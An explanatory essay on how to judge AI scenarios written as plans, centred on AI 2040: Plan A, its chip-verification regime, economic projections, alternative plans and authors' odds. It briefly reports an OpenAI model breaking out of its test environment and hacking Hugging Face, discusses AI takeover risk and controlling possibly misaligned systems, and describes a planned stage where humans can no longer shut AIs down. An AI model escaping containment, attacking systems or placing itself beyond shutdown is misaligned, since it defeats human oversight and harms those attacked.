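# How to judge AI scenarios that are plans rather than predictions

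## Scenarios that predict, scenarios that explore and scenarios that recommend

A scenario is a written account of how the future might go. Some scenarios describe the world at one later date, others describe the events that lead there, and many do both. Historians of the method usually trace it to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked with the American military in the 1940s and 1950s. Energy companies, climate researchers and governments adopted it later, and people who study artificial intelligence took it up in the 2020s.

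Some scenarios can't be judged, or at least not fully, by whether they come true, which is the test readers tend to apply. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially every mental task) until 2040. The group calls this course of action Plan A and writes that the story is not its best guess about the future. If 2040 arrives and no such agreement has ever existed, the scenario will not have failed as a prediction, because it was not one. A plan can still be bad, either because it rests on mistakes about the world or because a reader dislikes its aim. But it is unclear what would count as a mistake about the world when nobody said the events would happen.

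### What will happen, what can happen, how to reach a target

Several schemes for classifying scenarios separate probable, possible and preferable futures. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) kept that division but based it on what the user of a scenario needs to know. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", explorative scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?"

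Each category has two subtypes, named in FoAM's *scenario methods*, a set of working notes. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts, which give the outcome if events follow their most likely course, or what-if scenarios, which give the outcome if a particular event occurs, such as a bank failure or an election result. Explorative scenarios are external when they vary things the user cannot control, such as the oil price for a small country, and strategic when they vary the user's own choices. A normative scenario is preserving if adjusting the present system is enough to reach the target, as when a city meets an air-quality limit by buying cleaner buses. It is transforming if the present system is itself the obstacle, as it would be for a city that had to stop depending on cars.

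Börjeson and colleagues concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who were among the first to develop scenarios, would not have called anything predictive a scenario. In their typology, a normative scenario starts from a given target, so an analyst can work out how a country might reach zero emissions without having an opinion on whether it should. Plan A goes further, because it sets its own goal and urges others to pursue it. In this stronger sense, a normative scenario is a story of how people could reach a chosen goal, which its authors offer as a recommendation.

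### Working backwards from the goal

The best-known method for writing normative scenarios is backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, places the method's first use slightly earlier, in the "soft path" energy studies that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, including those of Amory Lovins. In those studies, experts described an energy future they thought desirable, and analysts then examined how feasible it was. Robinson's 1990 paper, *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict*, extended the method to national problems of environment and development over 20 to 100 years.

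Robinson objected to forecasting because of its effect on policy. How much electricity a country will use in thirty years depends heavily on decisions its government hasn't made yet. A forecaster has to assume something about those decisions, and the easy assumption is that past trends will continue. If the government then builds power stations to match the forecast, cheap and plentiful electricity helps create the demand. The forecast turns out to be accurate, but that isn't evidence that the country chose well.

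A second difficulty is that the likely future may be the one to avoid. Mander and colleagues (2008), reviewing energy scenarios for the United Kingdom, point out that a problem like climate change calls for responses that move society off its long-term trends. A method that extends those trends will not find such responses. Saglietti (2026) concludes more generally from Robinson's work that futures are a matter of choice as well as likelihood.

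Backcasters still have to make predictions, even though they don't claim that the whole scenario is the likely future. Suppose the goal is a country heated without gas by 2050. Working backwards, the analyst may decide that most homes need heat pumps by 2045, that installers must therefore fit a certain number a year from 2030, and that training colleges must expand before then. Each step depends on an if-then claim, such as that enough people will enrol if the colleges expand, or that the installations will happen if enough people enrol. These claims are about how students, firms and householders behave, and any of them may be false.

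### An AI scenario of each type

The best-known predictive scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set out their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Their method fits that goal. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They were not trying to reach any particular ending, whereas a backcaster fixes the ending first. They later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises, and the disclaimer covers that branch too. In a footnote, which *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* reproduces, they also deny mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling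 prophecy, and say they hope that what they depict does not happen.

Whether it came true is a crude test even for a best-guess scenario, because its authors can find it more likely than its rivals and still expect to be wrong about much of it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that they had to fill in many details they thought unlikely. For example, he recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the story gives its AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 in the story as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. A long story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. Ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, have only about an 11% chance of all occurring.

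Explorative scenarios carry no such expectation. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, which range from Slow Burn, where progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to Take-Off, where AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office first built a set like this in 2023. It took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted to choose the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office split off job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the evidence.

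The office gives no likelihoods for the five worlds. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that an official can add a policy to each world and see how it fares. It does not treat the five as exclusive, since the real future may contain elements of each. The office would have erred if one of the worlds contradicted itself, or if the set were so narrow that a policy could pass in all five and then fail in a sixth that people could reasonably have foreseen. It will not have erred just because nothing like Take-Off has happened by 2030.

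Exploratory scenarios, unlike forecasts, can be chosen for reasons other than likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* began with nine yes-or-no questions about AI, which allow 512 combinations, and narrowed these to a manageable number. One combination it dropped was a world with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) but no large-scale misuse. The Centre did not think this world unlikely, but it thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policymakers. That choice would be indefensible in a forecast but is reasonable in an exploratory exercise. However, a reader who took the published scenarios for a survey of likely futures would form too pessimistic a view of open models.

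Normative writing about AI existed before Plan A, mostly in short form. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes "theories of victory", accounts of how humanity might avert an existential catastrophe. It notes that researchers had published far less on these than on how catastrophes might come about. It proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. On the last requirement, it calculates that a plan that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year leaves a total risk of about 63% over a century, so a good plan has to keep lowering the yearly risk. This is a factual objection to a plan, and it applies whether or not anybody expects the plan to go ahead.

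Plan A is a full-length scenario of this type. Four of its six authors also wrote AI 2027, so largely the same people wrote down first what they expected and then what they wanted. In the post that launched Plan A, the AI Futures Project describes it as what should happen, as opposed to what will, and as plausible enough to aim for. Plan A still contains predictions. On its front page, the authors call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and explain that they recommend that governments carry out the plan and predict the effects that would follow. They had refused to mix recommendation and prediction in AI 2027, but in Plan A they do so openly and tell the reader roughly which parts are which.

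Other documents are harder to classify. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technologies, released AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In one, the world builds powerful but controllable AI tools with little capacity to act on their own. The other follows "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which technology develops from the bottom up with a strong emphasis on defence. The institute declines to prescribe a preferred outcome, and in *Two new AI futures mapped out* it calls the scenarios neither predictions nor endorsements, which suggests they are explorative. They also seem partly to recommend, because both worlds are attractive, the programme behind them is called Existential Hope, and the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists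 them among explorations of positive futures. Some of their milestones can also be forecast in the ordinary way, and the Foresight Institute had the forecasting site Metaculus open questions on milestones from each scenario, with a $5,000 prize for the best comments.

The UK scenarios are also mixed, though less obviously. Alongside five futures without probabilities, the Government Office for Science publishes findings that are predictions, for instance that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the frontier. Börjeson and colleagues noted that one study can contain scenarios of different types. To know what would count as a mistake, a reader therefore has to look at the individual claims and not only at the report's label.

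### Five kinds of claim in a plan

A couple who own a flat want to move house before their daughter starts school in September, so they write a month-by-month plan. The plan as a whole probably won't happen in every detail, but it contains five different kinds of claim, and each kind can go wrong in its own way.

| Kind of claim | In the couple's plan | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
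| Goal | Live within walking distance of the school by September | Reaching it would not give them what they care about, or its parts conflict |
| Baseline: what happens without the plan | If they stay, the school run will take an hour each way | Staying would be much better or worse than they think |
| Recommended acts | Put the flat on the market in February at £300,000 | They cannot do it, or another course open to them would serve the goal better |
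| Conditional forecasts: what follows if they take a step | At that price, a buyer will make an offer within eight weeks | They ask that price and no buyer comes |
| Stipulations: what the plan assumes by choice | Both of them save £1,000 a month, which they have never managed before | It contradicts another part of the plan, or it assumes away the problem |

A goal is not true or false in the way a forecast is, and sensible people may want different things. But a goal can still rest on a mistake about the facts. If a couple want a house within walking distance of a particular school, the school may be about to close, or every house that near may cost more than they are willing to pay.

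The baseline is an ordinary prediction. It deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because readers compare the plan with it, and a baseline that is too pessimistic can make almost any plan look good. If the school run would really take only twenty minutes without the move, a costly and disruptive move looks much less attractive, even if the rest of the plan is sound.

Whether a recommendation is good depends on whether people can carry it out and what else they could do. Advising a couple to sell their flat in February can be bad advice because they cannot have it ready by then, or because renting it out would have achieved the same goal with less risk. The objection that they will probably dither until May may be true, and may be a reason to write a different plan, but it does not show that selling in February would have been a mistake.

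A conditional forecast is tested only if its condition is met. The couple's forecast is that a buyer will appear if they ask £300,000 for their flat. If they never put it on the market, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. If they list it at that price and nobody comes, they were wrong, or at least less right than they thought. If they had put the chance of a buyer at 70%, one slow spring would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

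Stipulations cause the most confusion, because an author can state one in the same words as a forecast. When the couple stipulate that they will save £1,000 a month, they are asking what would become possible if they did, rather than predicting that they will. The answer is useful because they can decide to save. A plan that stipulates a buyer who pays £50,000 over the asking price teaches them nothing, because finding that buyer was the difficulty, and the plan does not advise the buyer. As a rough rule, a plan can fairly stipulate that the people it advises will follow the advice, but stipulating that everyone else will cooperate usually assumes what the plan was supposed to work out. Some stipulations are only there for convenience, such as a fixed date where the author is unsure, and they do little harm as long as the plan has no hidden dependence on them.

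Plan A contains all five. Its goal is to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI and reach a flourishing future. Its baseline is that the present race between companies, left alone, ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which a reader can dispute without judging the plan. The central recommended act is an international deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some of the writing to Plan A, gives the clearest account of which parts are stipulated and which are forecast. Alexander explains that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. A critic who objects that no American government would be so wise is therefore disputing a stipulation. The objection that China would refuse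 the deal does need an answer, because it challenges a conditional forecast.

Alexander's account, which he offers as his own opinion and not the group's, seems to treat the scenario's 2029 agreement between the United States and China as a conditional forecast. The division on the scenario's front page would make it advice to Beijing instead, if carrying out the plan is the recommendation and only the later effects are predictions, because China's signature is part of carrying out the plan. If Washington made a serious offer and Beijing turned it down, the authors would have been wrong on the first reading, but on the second Beijing would only have ignored their advice. Even on the first reading, Alexander reports only that they find China's agreement plausible, so a single refusal would count against their view without settling the question.

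## AI 2040: Plan A, the most detailed AI scenario written as a plan

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The scenario runs from 2027 to 2040, and its turning point is an agreement between Washington and Beijing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), published the same day, the authors want to slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. The main text is 90 pages long, and more than a dozen supplements cover topics such as how to inspect a data centre, how fast the economy could grow and how to divide up the galaxies.

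Six people signed Plan A: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column that follows the text chapter by chapter. Press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group. He supplied much of the thinking behind the plan and wrote a good deal of the prose. Dean led the work on verification and economics, Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Lifland managed the project and wrote several supplements.

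The authors have kept revising the text since July. Their changelog lists corrections and updated supplements as late as 23 September 2026, and they added a one-page summary for policymakers that month. These revisions may be why some of the published figures disagree. Hamamoto, who writes for a Japanese consultancy and used AI to help produce the column, reread the text and supplements on 4 October and corrected eight points in an earlier version of it.

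AI 2040: Plan A stipulates that America chooses wisely while everyone else behaves believably, according to Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast in August that the scenario just assumes the government does what its authors recommend. They wrote it as a story because they think many plans turn out to be unworkable once somebody describes them in detail.

### The 2028 election and the 2029 decision

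The first two years look much like 2026. AI agents improve and AI companies grow richer, but software engineers still have jobs, increasingly managing agents. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that does not change the race between companies. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. "AI 2040: Plan A" does not specify who wins, but the winner carries out the AI policy they campaigned on.

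The new president has to head off the baseline, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post. In the group's short story of an unrestrained race, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence follows in early 2031. The authors took the baseline's 2030 date from Larsen, who gave roughly even odds that things would move that fast or faster. Kokotajlo expects less time, and told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

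In 2029 the US president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a joint regime to China. American officials have concluded that they can't control the situation while the race lasts, and their analysts keep warning that if America slowed down alone, China would keep racing and gain a dangerous advantage.

China accepts, and the authors had to supply believable reasons. Chinese leaders in the story worry about job losses, social disruption and rogue AI, much as the Americans do, and they also fear what America might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. As Astral Codex Ten points out, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

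Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal, because a country that already regulates its own companies would find it easier to get China to agree. On 5 August the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, which it hopes could later expand into an international agreement.

### Checking on a rival that nobody trusts

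Neither government relies on the other's word, so the deal depends on counting chips. AI software is easy to copy and hide, but the newest models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make and which are housed in very large buildings. Under the crude rules of the first year, all new training of AI models stops, while existing models remain available to customers. Big data-centre owners and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth of AI chips. Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.

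Within a year the inspectors have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI). They still can't trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because the chips are no longer in service. Satellite images help them trace half of these, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Astral Codex Ten puts the untracked share at 1.5%, and other accounts often repeat that figure. Most other countries have joined by then, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

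Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The first is to buy time by slowing down whenever high confidence in safety requires it. The second is total research transparency. Companies publish almost everything that goes on in the data centres where they train models, including their algorithms, but customers' conversations with chatbots stay private. Outsiders can then see whether a company is following the safety rules, or has trained a chatbot used by 100 million people to favour a political candidate. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long interview with Kokotajlo, describes a system with no global regulator, in which each country regulates its own companies and everyone can check what the others are doing.

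Some of the equipment for this isn't ready. For example, inspectors need a way to make a data centre very inefficient for training while still letting it answer customers' questions, perhaps by limiting how fast its chips can exchange data. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that some of the work on converting data centres in this way is in progress, but more is needed.

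The third principle, spreading AI broadly, follows largely from the first two. If progress is slow and the algorithms are public, other companies can catch up, and in the story dozens of them in many countries do.

The fourth principle, reversibility, addresses a problem that the other three create. If the deal held for a few years and then broke down, both sides would race again with far more chips than they had at the start. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. The Consortium therefore tries to make progress through bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public.

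Plan A also makes the new data centres easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Both America and China hold switches that can wreck the new sites. As a second safeguard, in case somebody has tampered with the switches, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Kokotajlo describes this safeguard as "very dumb". If the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would destroy their chips first. Both sides would then have roughly the compute they had in 2029, and less reason to fire missiles at each other. Kokotajlo says that governments could carry out Plan A without these measures, but at greater risk.

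### The boom and the pause

From 2030, companies train steadily better models under a capability ceiling that America and China raise together. American output normally grows by about 3% a year. In the story it grows by about 50% in 2032, while the summary by 80,000 Hours gives growth of about 85% by 2032–33. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by economic value in 2032, and about 85% in 2035.

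Governments in this scenario try to hold growth down because they worry that one country could outgrow its rival and then crush it. In Alexander's example, if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. So the members confine AI-run industry to special zones that all of them monitor, and they cap growth at about one doubling a year. They also agree to split compute and robots, with 35% for America, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

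Companies pay for permits to run compute and robots, and most of the fees go to American adults as a citizen's dividend. The dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. Alexander's launch-day post instead gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. People outside America receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the authors call "a concession to political reality" and do not consider fair. They say they are uncertain about all these amounts, which come from their own economic model, but confident that AI would make governments very rich.

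In the scenario, most people stop working. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, but Hamamoto found an employment rate that falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Either the authors revised the figure or the two numbers measure different things. Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need materially, but finds the social effects much harder to predict.

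Alexander admits that a reader may wonder where American politicians would find the will to manage all this sensibly. The authors hope that today's AI forecasting tools will develop into advisers that voters and politicians trust and that can show convincingly which policies would work.

In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capability. Companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres under constant supervision. The authors think this can work for AIs at this level but not for superintelligence. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. The chapter for 2038 is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science", and the one for 2039 is titled "Beginning to Trust AIs". If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely under the plan.

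"AI 2040: Plan A" avoids waiting longer than necessary, mainly because its authors doubt that the deal would last. They put the chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades before 2040 at about 50%. Alexander compares it to arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group also calculates that hidden compute would give a cheat a decisive advantage, though only after more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't find every computer that powerful.

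### The handover

Around 2040, people are confident enough in their AIs to give them lasting power. Alexander divides government into two layers. Presidents and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy, but the AIs get the final say over a few things that could end in disaster, such as nuclear weapons. If somebody attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Governments gradually hand over more institutions and equipment until humans can no longer shut the AIs down.

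Regulators also loosen the limits on capability, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins. This advance comes soon after the handover partly for the sake of the story. Alexander writes that if the AIs asked for more time, even until 2100, to be sure they had solved everything, people should agree. The authors describe what superintelligence does afterwards, including the auctions for galaxies, only in an epilogue and a supplement, because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. They write that even with all these good choices, Plan A works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time".

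### The other plans and the authors' odds

The president in 2029 has alternatives, and the authors wrote a short scenario for each of the main ones:

- **Plan D**, the default, is to race through the automation of AI research at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety.
- **Plan C** is to slow down by a few months for safety's sake, but never by so much that China could overtake.
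- **Plan B** is to slow down in the same way and gain extra time by sabotaging China's AI programme, with cyberattacks or physical strikes.
- **Plan S** is to shut down frontier development worldwide, for at least a few years and perhaps indefinitely.

In the short scenarios for B, C and D, any talks with China fail because America won't let China verify American compliance. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. But they prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to fail within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime.

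Lifland compares the plans in a supplement, and Hamamoto reproduces the figures. The outcomes are Lifland's median estimates, assuming the government attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C in which domestic regulation, and not just the leading company's restraint, slows AI development.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could seize control | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
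|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The authors also disagree with one another. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. All five who gave estimates agree that Plan D is the most likely to happen, and Larsen gives it a 50% chance.

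80,000 Hours, whose interview dates from 27 and 28 July, gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" will be adopted, compared with 3–15% in the supplement. The looser description would tend to raise the odds. News may also explain part of the difference. In July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On 3 August the Lawfare interviewer said that Kokotajlo had responded by raising the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowering that of Plan D from 30% to 20%. His earlier 15% was the top of the supplement's range, so this change alone would bring the top close to 20%, but it doesn't explain why the bottom is 5% rather than 3%.

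Even if governments adopted Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The individual authors' estimates in the supplement imply a higher risk, with a 19% to 30% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A. The figures may differ because Kokotajlo had a better-run version of the plan in mind, or because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

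## The view that writing out the scenario is itself a test of the plan

People at the AI Futures Project spent most of a year on a plan that they think will probably not happen. They did this partly to find out whether the plan is coherent, and they think writing it as a story is a good way to do that. The group's October 2025 blog post, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, makes the fullest case for this view. The method is to take a proposal, try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and notice where the story becomes hard to write. The group thinks many proposals for handling AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do a wide range of work as well as people can) fail this test.

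Scenario scrutiny starts from a single plan and looks for its faults. It differs from scenario planning, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. The UK government's five AI worlds are for scenario planning.

### Where the story gets hard to write

Writing out the scenario can show that a proposal has almost no content. Somebody who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI, for example, has to decide which nations join, how those nations vote, who guards the data centres, and what happens when a member leaves to build its own system. If they have no answers, they have expressed a value rather than made a proposal. The group calls such phrases "applause lights", though it adds that not every call for multinational development is one.

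Other proposals depend on a bad analogy with past automation. It created new jobs for the workers it displaced, so a government might plan to retrain people again, but earlier machines could not also do the new jobs. In a scenario where AI takes over all office work, the former office workers move into manual trades or into jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to say how many such jobs exist, and how long it will be before automated researchers solve robotics and machines take over the trades too. Someone who expects robotics to take thirty years could still write a scenario in which retraining works for a generation, but writing it would show that the policy depends on robotics being that slow.

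Writing out the story can also expose an inconsistency. An early draft of Plan A had America and China agree to a pause, but much of the technology for verifying one did not exist. Its writers noticed this while drafting and added a crash programme to build it.

### Win the race, then what?

Many American AI strategies amount to reaching AGI before China does. The group responds by citing Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, who asks, "Then what?" Gwern imagines that America wins and demonstrates its AGI publicly. Xi Jinping realizes he has badly miscalculated and declares a national emergency, and China sets out to build its own AGI within a year. During that year, America has millions of AGIs and must decide what they should do.

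Gwern lists several options for America. It could hack China's AI programmes as aggressively as it dares, short of nuclear war. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, although China has a veto in the Security Council. It could license the technology to China in order to placate it. Or it could do nothing, and enjoy economic growth of more than 10% until the Chinese systems arrive.

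"Win the race" is a different plan depending on the answer. Hacking works only if America can sabotage a nuclear-armed state that expects it, which is roughly the bet in Plan B. Licensing gives away the lead America raced to get, and if Washington would settle for that, it could have offered terms before the race. Doing nothing leaves America richer for a year but not obviously safer.

A serious advocate of racing would probably give an answer that isn't on Gwern's list, which is to have the AGIs build superintelligence during that year so that no rival could ever catch up. That would give the lead a purpose, but America would then have to keep control of a superintelligence built in a hurry, and an advocate who only talked about beating China never had to defend the claim that it could. Someone could still reasonably favour racing because a year's lead for America is better than a year's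 lead for China, but that is a much weaker claim than saying America would win.

### A liability law in 2027

The group uses AI liability as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. A strict liability law makes a company pay for harm its product causes, even if the company was careful. To test the policy, the group returns to AI 2027. OpenBrain, the leading American AI company in the story, is using a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, and does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

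OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting Agent-4 down would cripple its research and give DeepCent the lead. If Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, the law might have prevented some risky public releases, but it would give OpenBrain little reason to choose differently now. The threat of damages deters a company only if it expects someone to survive to collect them, and nobody would survive the outcome that matters most here.

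The authors allow two replies. The first is that a reader may find this scenario implausible and worry more about criminals misusing AI. Courts would survive most such attacks, so a company that expected to pay damages would take more care. The disagreement is then about which future is likely, and the authors are pleased if the story brings that out. They criticize people who do expect a race and misaligned AI but recommend liability anyway. The second reply is that liability was only ever meant to solve part of the problem.

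The test itself also has a weakness, because it adds the law in 2026 and then examines only one crisis in 2027. If the law had made investors and insurers wary from the start, OpenBrain might have reached that crisis with a weaker system, or with better evidence about whether Agent-4 was safe. With DeepCent so close behind, the difference might have been small. But whoever picks the scene strongly influences the result, so it would be fairer to let a defender of the policy write the years before the crisis.

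### Is the world in equilibrium?

Many plans depend on some government or company passing up an advantage for no apparent reason. To catch this, the AI Futures Project suggests asking "Is the world in equilibrium?" In an equilibrium, every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If the world in the scenario is not in equilibrium, some actor has a reason to act differently, and the writer should either let it do so or explain why it doesn't. Ignorance and failure to coordinate are acceptable explanations as long as the writer states them.

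Suppose a scenario has two countries sign a treaty to stop building more powerful AI. Both were racing the day before, and each would still gain from a secret lead, so each looks for a way around the treaty, perhaps a hidden data centre or a loophole in the definitions. The writer adds inspectors, then has to ask how a host government would mislead them. Much of the chip-counting in Plan A seems to come from this kind of reasoning. The group also recommends "what if?" questions, such as what happens if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip supply chain.

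A reader commented on the post that national leaders often don't act in the national interest, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and America's incoherent export controls. If Xi insulted Trump's AI programme on national television, the reader wrote, both countries' incentives would stay the same, but American policy would shift massively. The AI Futures Project replied that the world need not be in equilibrium, and that the question is a "sanity check". If a plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from its incentives, that counts against the plan but isn't necessarily fatal. A planner may rely on a president's irrationality after arguing that he will probably be irrational in the required way.

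That seems a sensible allowance, but it addresses only half of the reader's worry, because a leader who acts on whim may also wreck an agreement that serves him well. The equilibrium question identifies plans that would fail even if everybody pursued their interests competently, but a plan that passes can still fail because somebody took offence.

Plan A does unevenly on this test. Foreign governments in the story follow their incentives, but the story simply assumes that America acts wisely. Acting wisely may also be in a president's interest, since a president presumably gains from avoiding a catastrophe. But in his follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen expects tens of trillions of dollars' worth of industry pressure against regulation and immense public pressure for it. If the industry's pressure is stronger, Plan A needs a president who defies it, and the story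 doesn't test whether a president would do so.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post found a gap in this part of the plan, asking why the American government in the story never takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that the Defense Production Act gives the government the legal authority, that voters dislike the companies, and that a candidate who promised a takeover would outflank the others. This is the equilibrium question applied to an election, and the reader could ask it because the scenario described the campaign.

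### What a success story proves

The group's claim is more modest than some of its rhetoric. If an advocate can't write a scenario in which their policies solve the hard problems, that is "a big red flag", but the policies may still be bad even if the advocate can write one. The group compares this to bidding for a construction contract. A firm submits a blueprint, a breakdown of costs and calculations showing that the building will stand. The client doesn't have to hire a firm that submits these, but can reasonably refuse to consider one that doesn't.

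Comparing a scenario to an engineering firm's calculations slightly overstates how well the scenario tests a plan. Another engineer can check the calculations against rules that builders have tested on thousands of buildings, but no such rules exist for treaties about superintelligence. A scenario only has to be plausible, and a skilled writer can make a poor plan sound plausible. A success story is therefore good evidence for a plan only if it would have been hard to write one for a bad plan, and nobody seems to have measured how hard that is.

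The evidence that scrutiny improves plans is mostly anecdotal, but not negligible. Writing the story exposed the missing verification technology, but Kokotajlo came to regret the lack of serious domestic regulation only after critics had read the result. A review called *Plan A by AI 2040* provides some outside support, since the reviewer had already analysed a similar outline and still found some of the added detail surprising. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Andy Masley, an early reviewer who was agnostic about the main assumptions but surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them.

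The authors also admit to four costs:

- Readers can get stuck on details, because a story does not show which parts its authors are confident about or which ones matter to the plan.
- A scenario takes much longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy policymakers.
- Writers may become more confident while staying confused about whatever they glossed over.
- Writers may also become attached to one future, partly because people tend to judge an event likelier when they can easily imagine it.

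They think the last of these may be the biggest risk. To address it, they recommend writing many scenarios and choosing policies that would work in most of them. So far they have written one plan at length and its main alternatives much more briefly.

### Policies that help only a little

Even the claim that a good proposal needs a success story is too strong for some policies. The authors partly concede this, saying that scenario scrutiny is most useful for "grand plan" proposals. In a footnote, they suggest a less demanding test for policies meant to help only at the margin. The advocate adds the policy to their default picture of the future. If the ending stays the same, the advocate looks for a scenario in which the policy does matter, then asks how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the default story to reach it.

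Seat belts pass this test easily. A belt makes a difference on very few journeys, but a story in which it does needs only an ordinary crash. The test works less well for a policy that could help in many unrelated ways. Suppose a government hires a few hundred AI specialists who would be useful in any of fifty possible emergencies. Each emergency has a 1% chance of happening, and no two can both happen. Any single story about the specialists looks contrived, yet there is a 50% chance that they will be useful.

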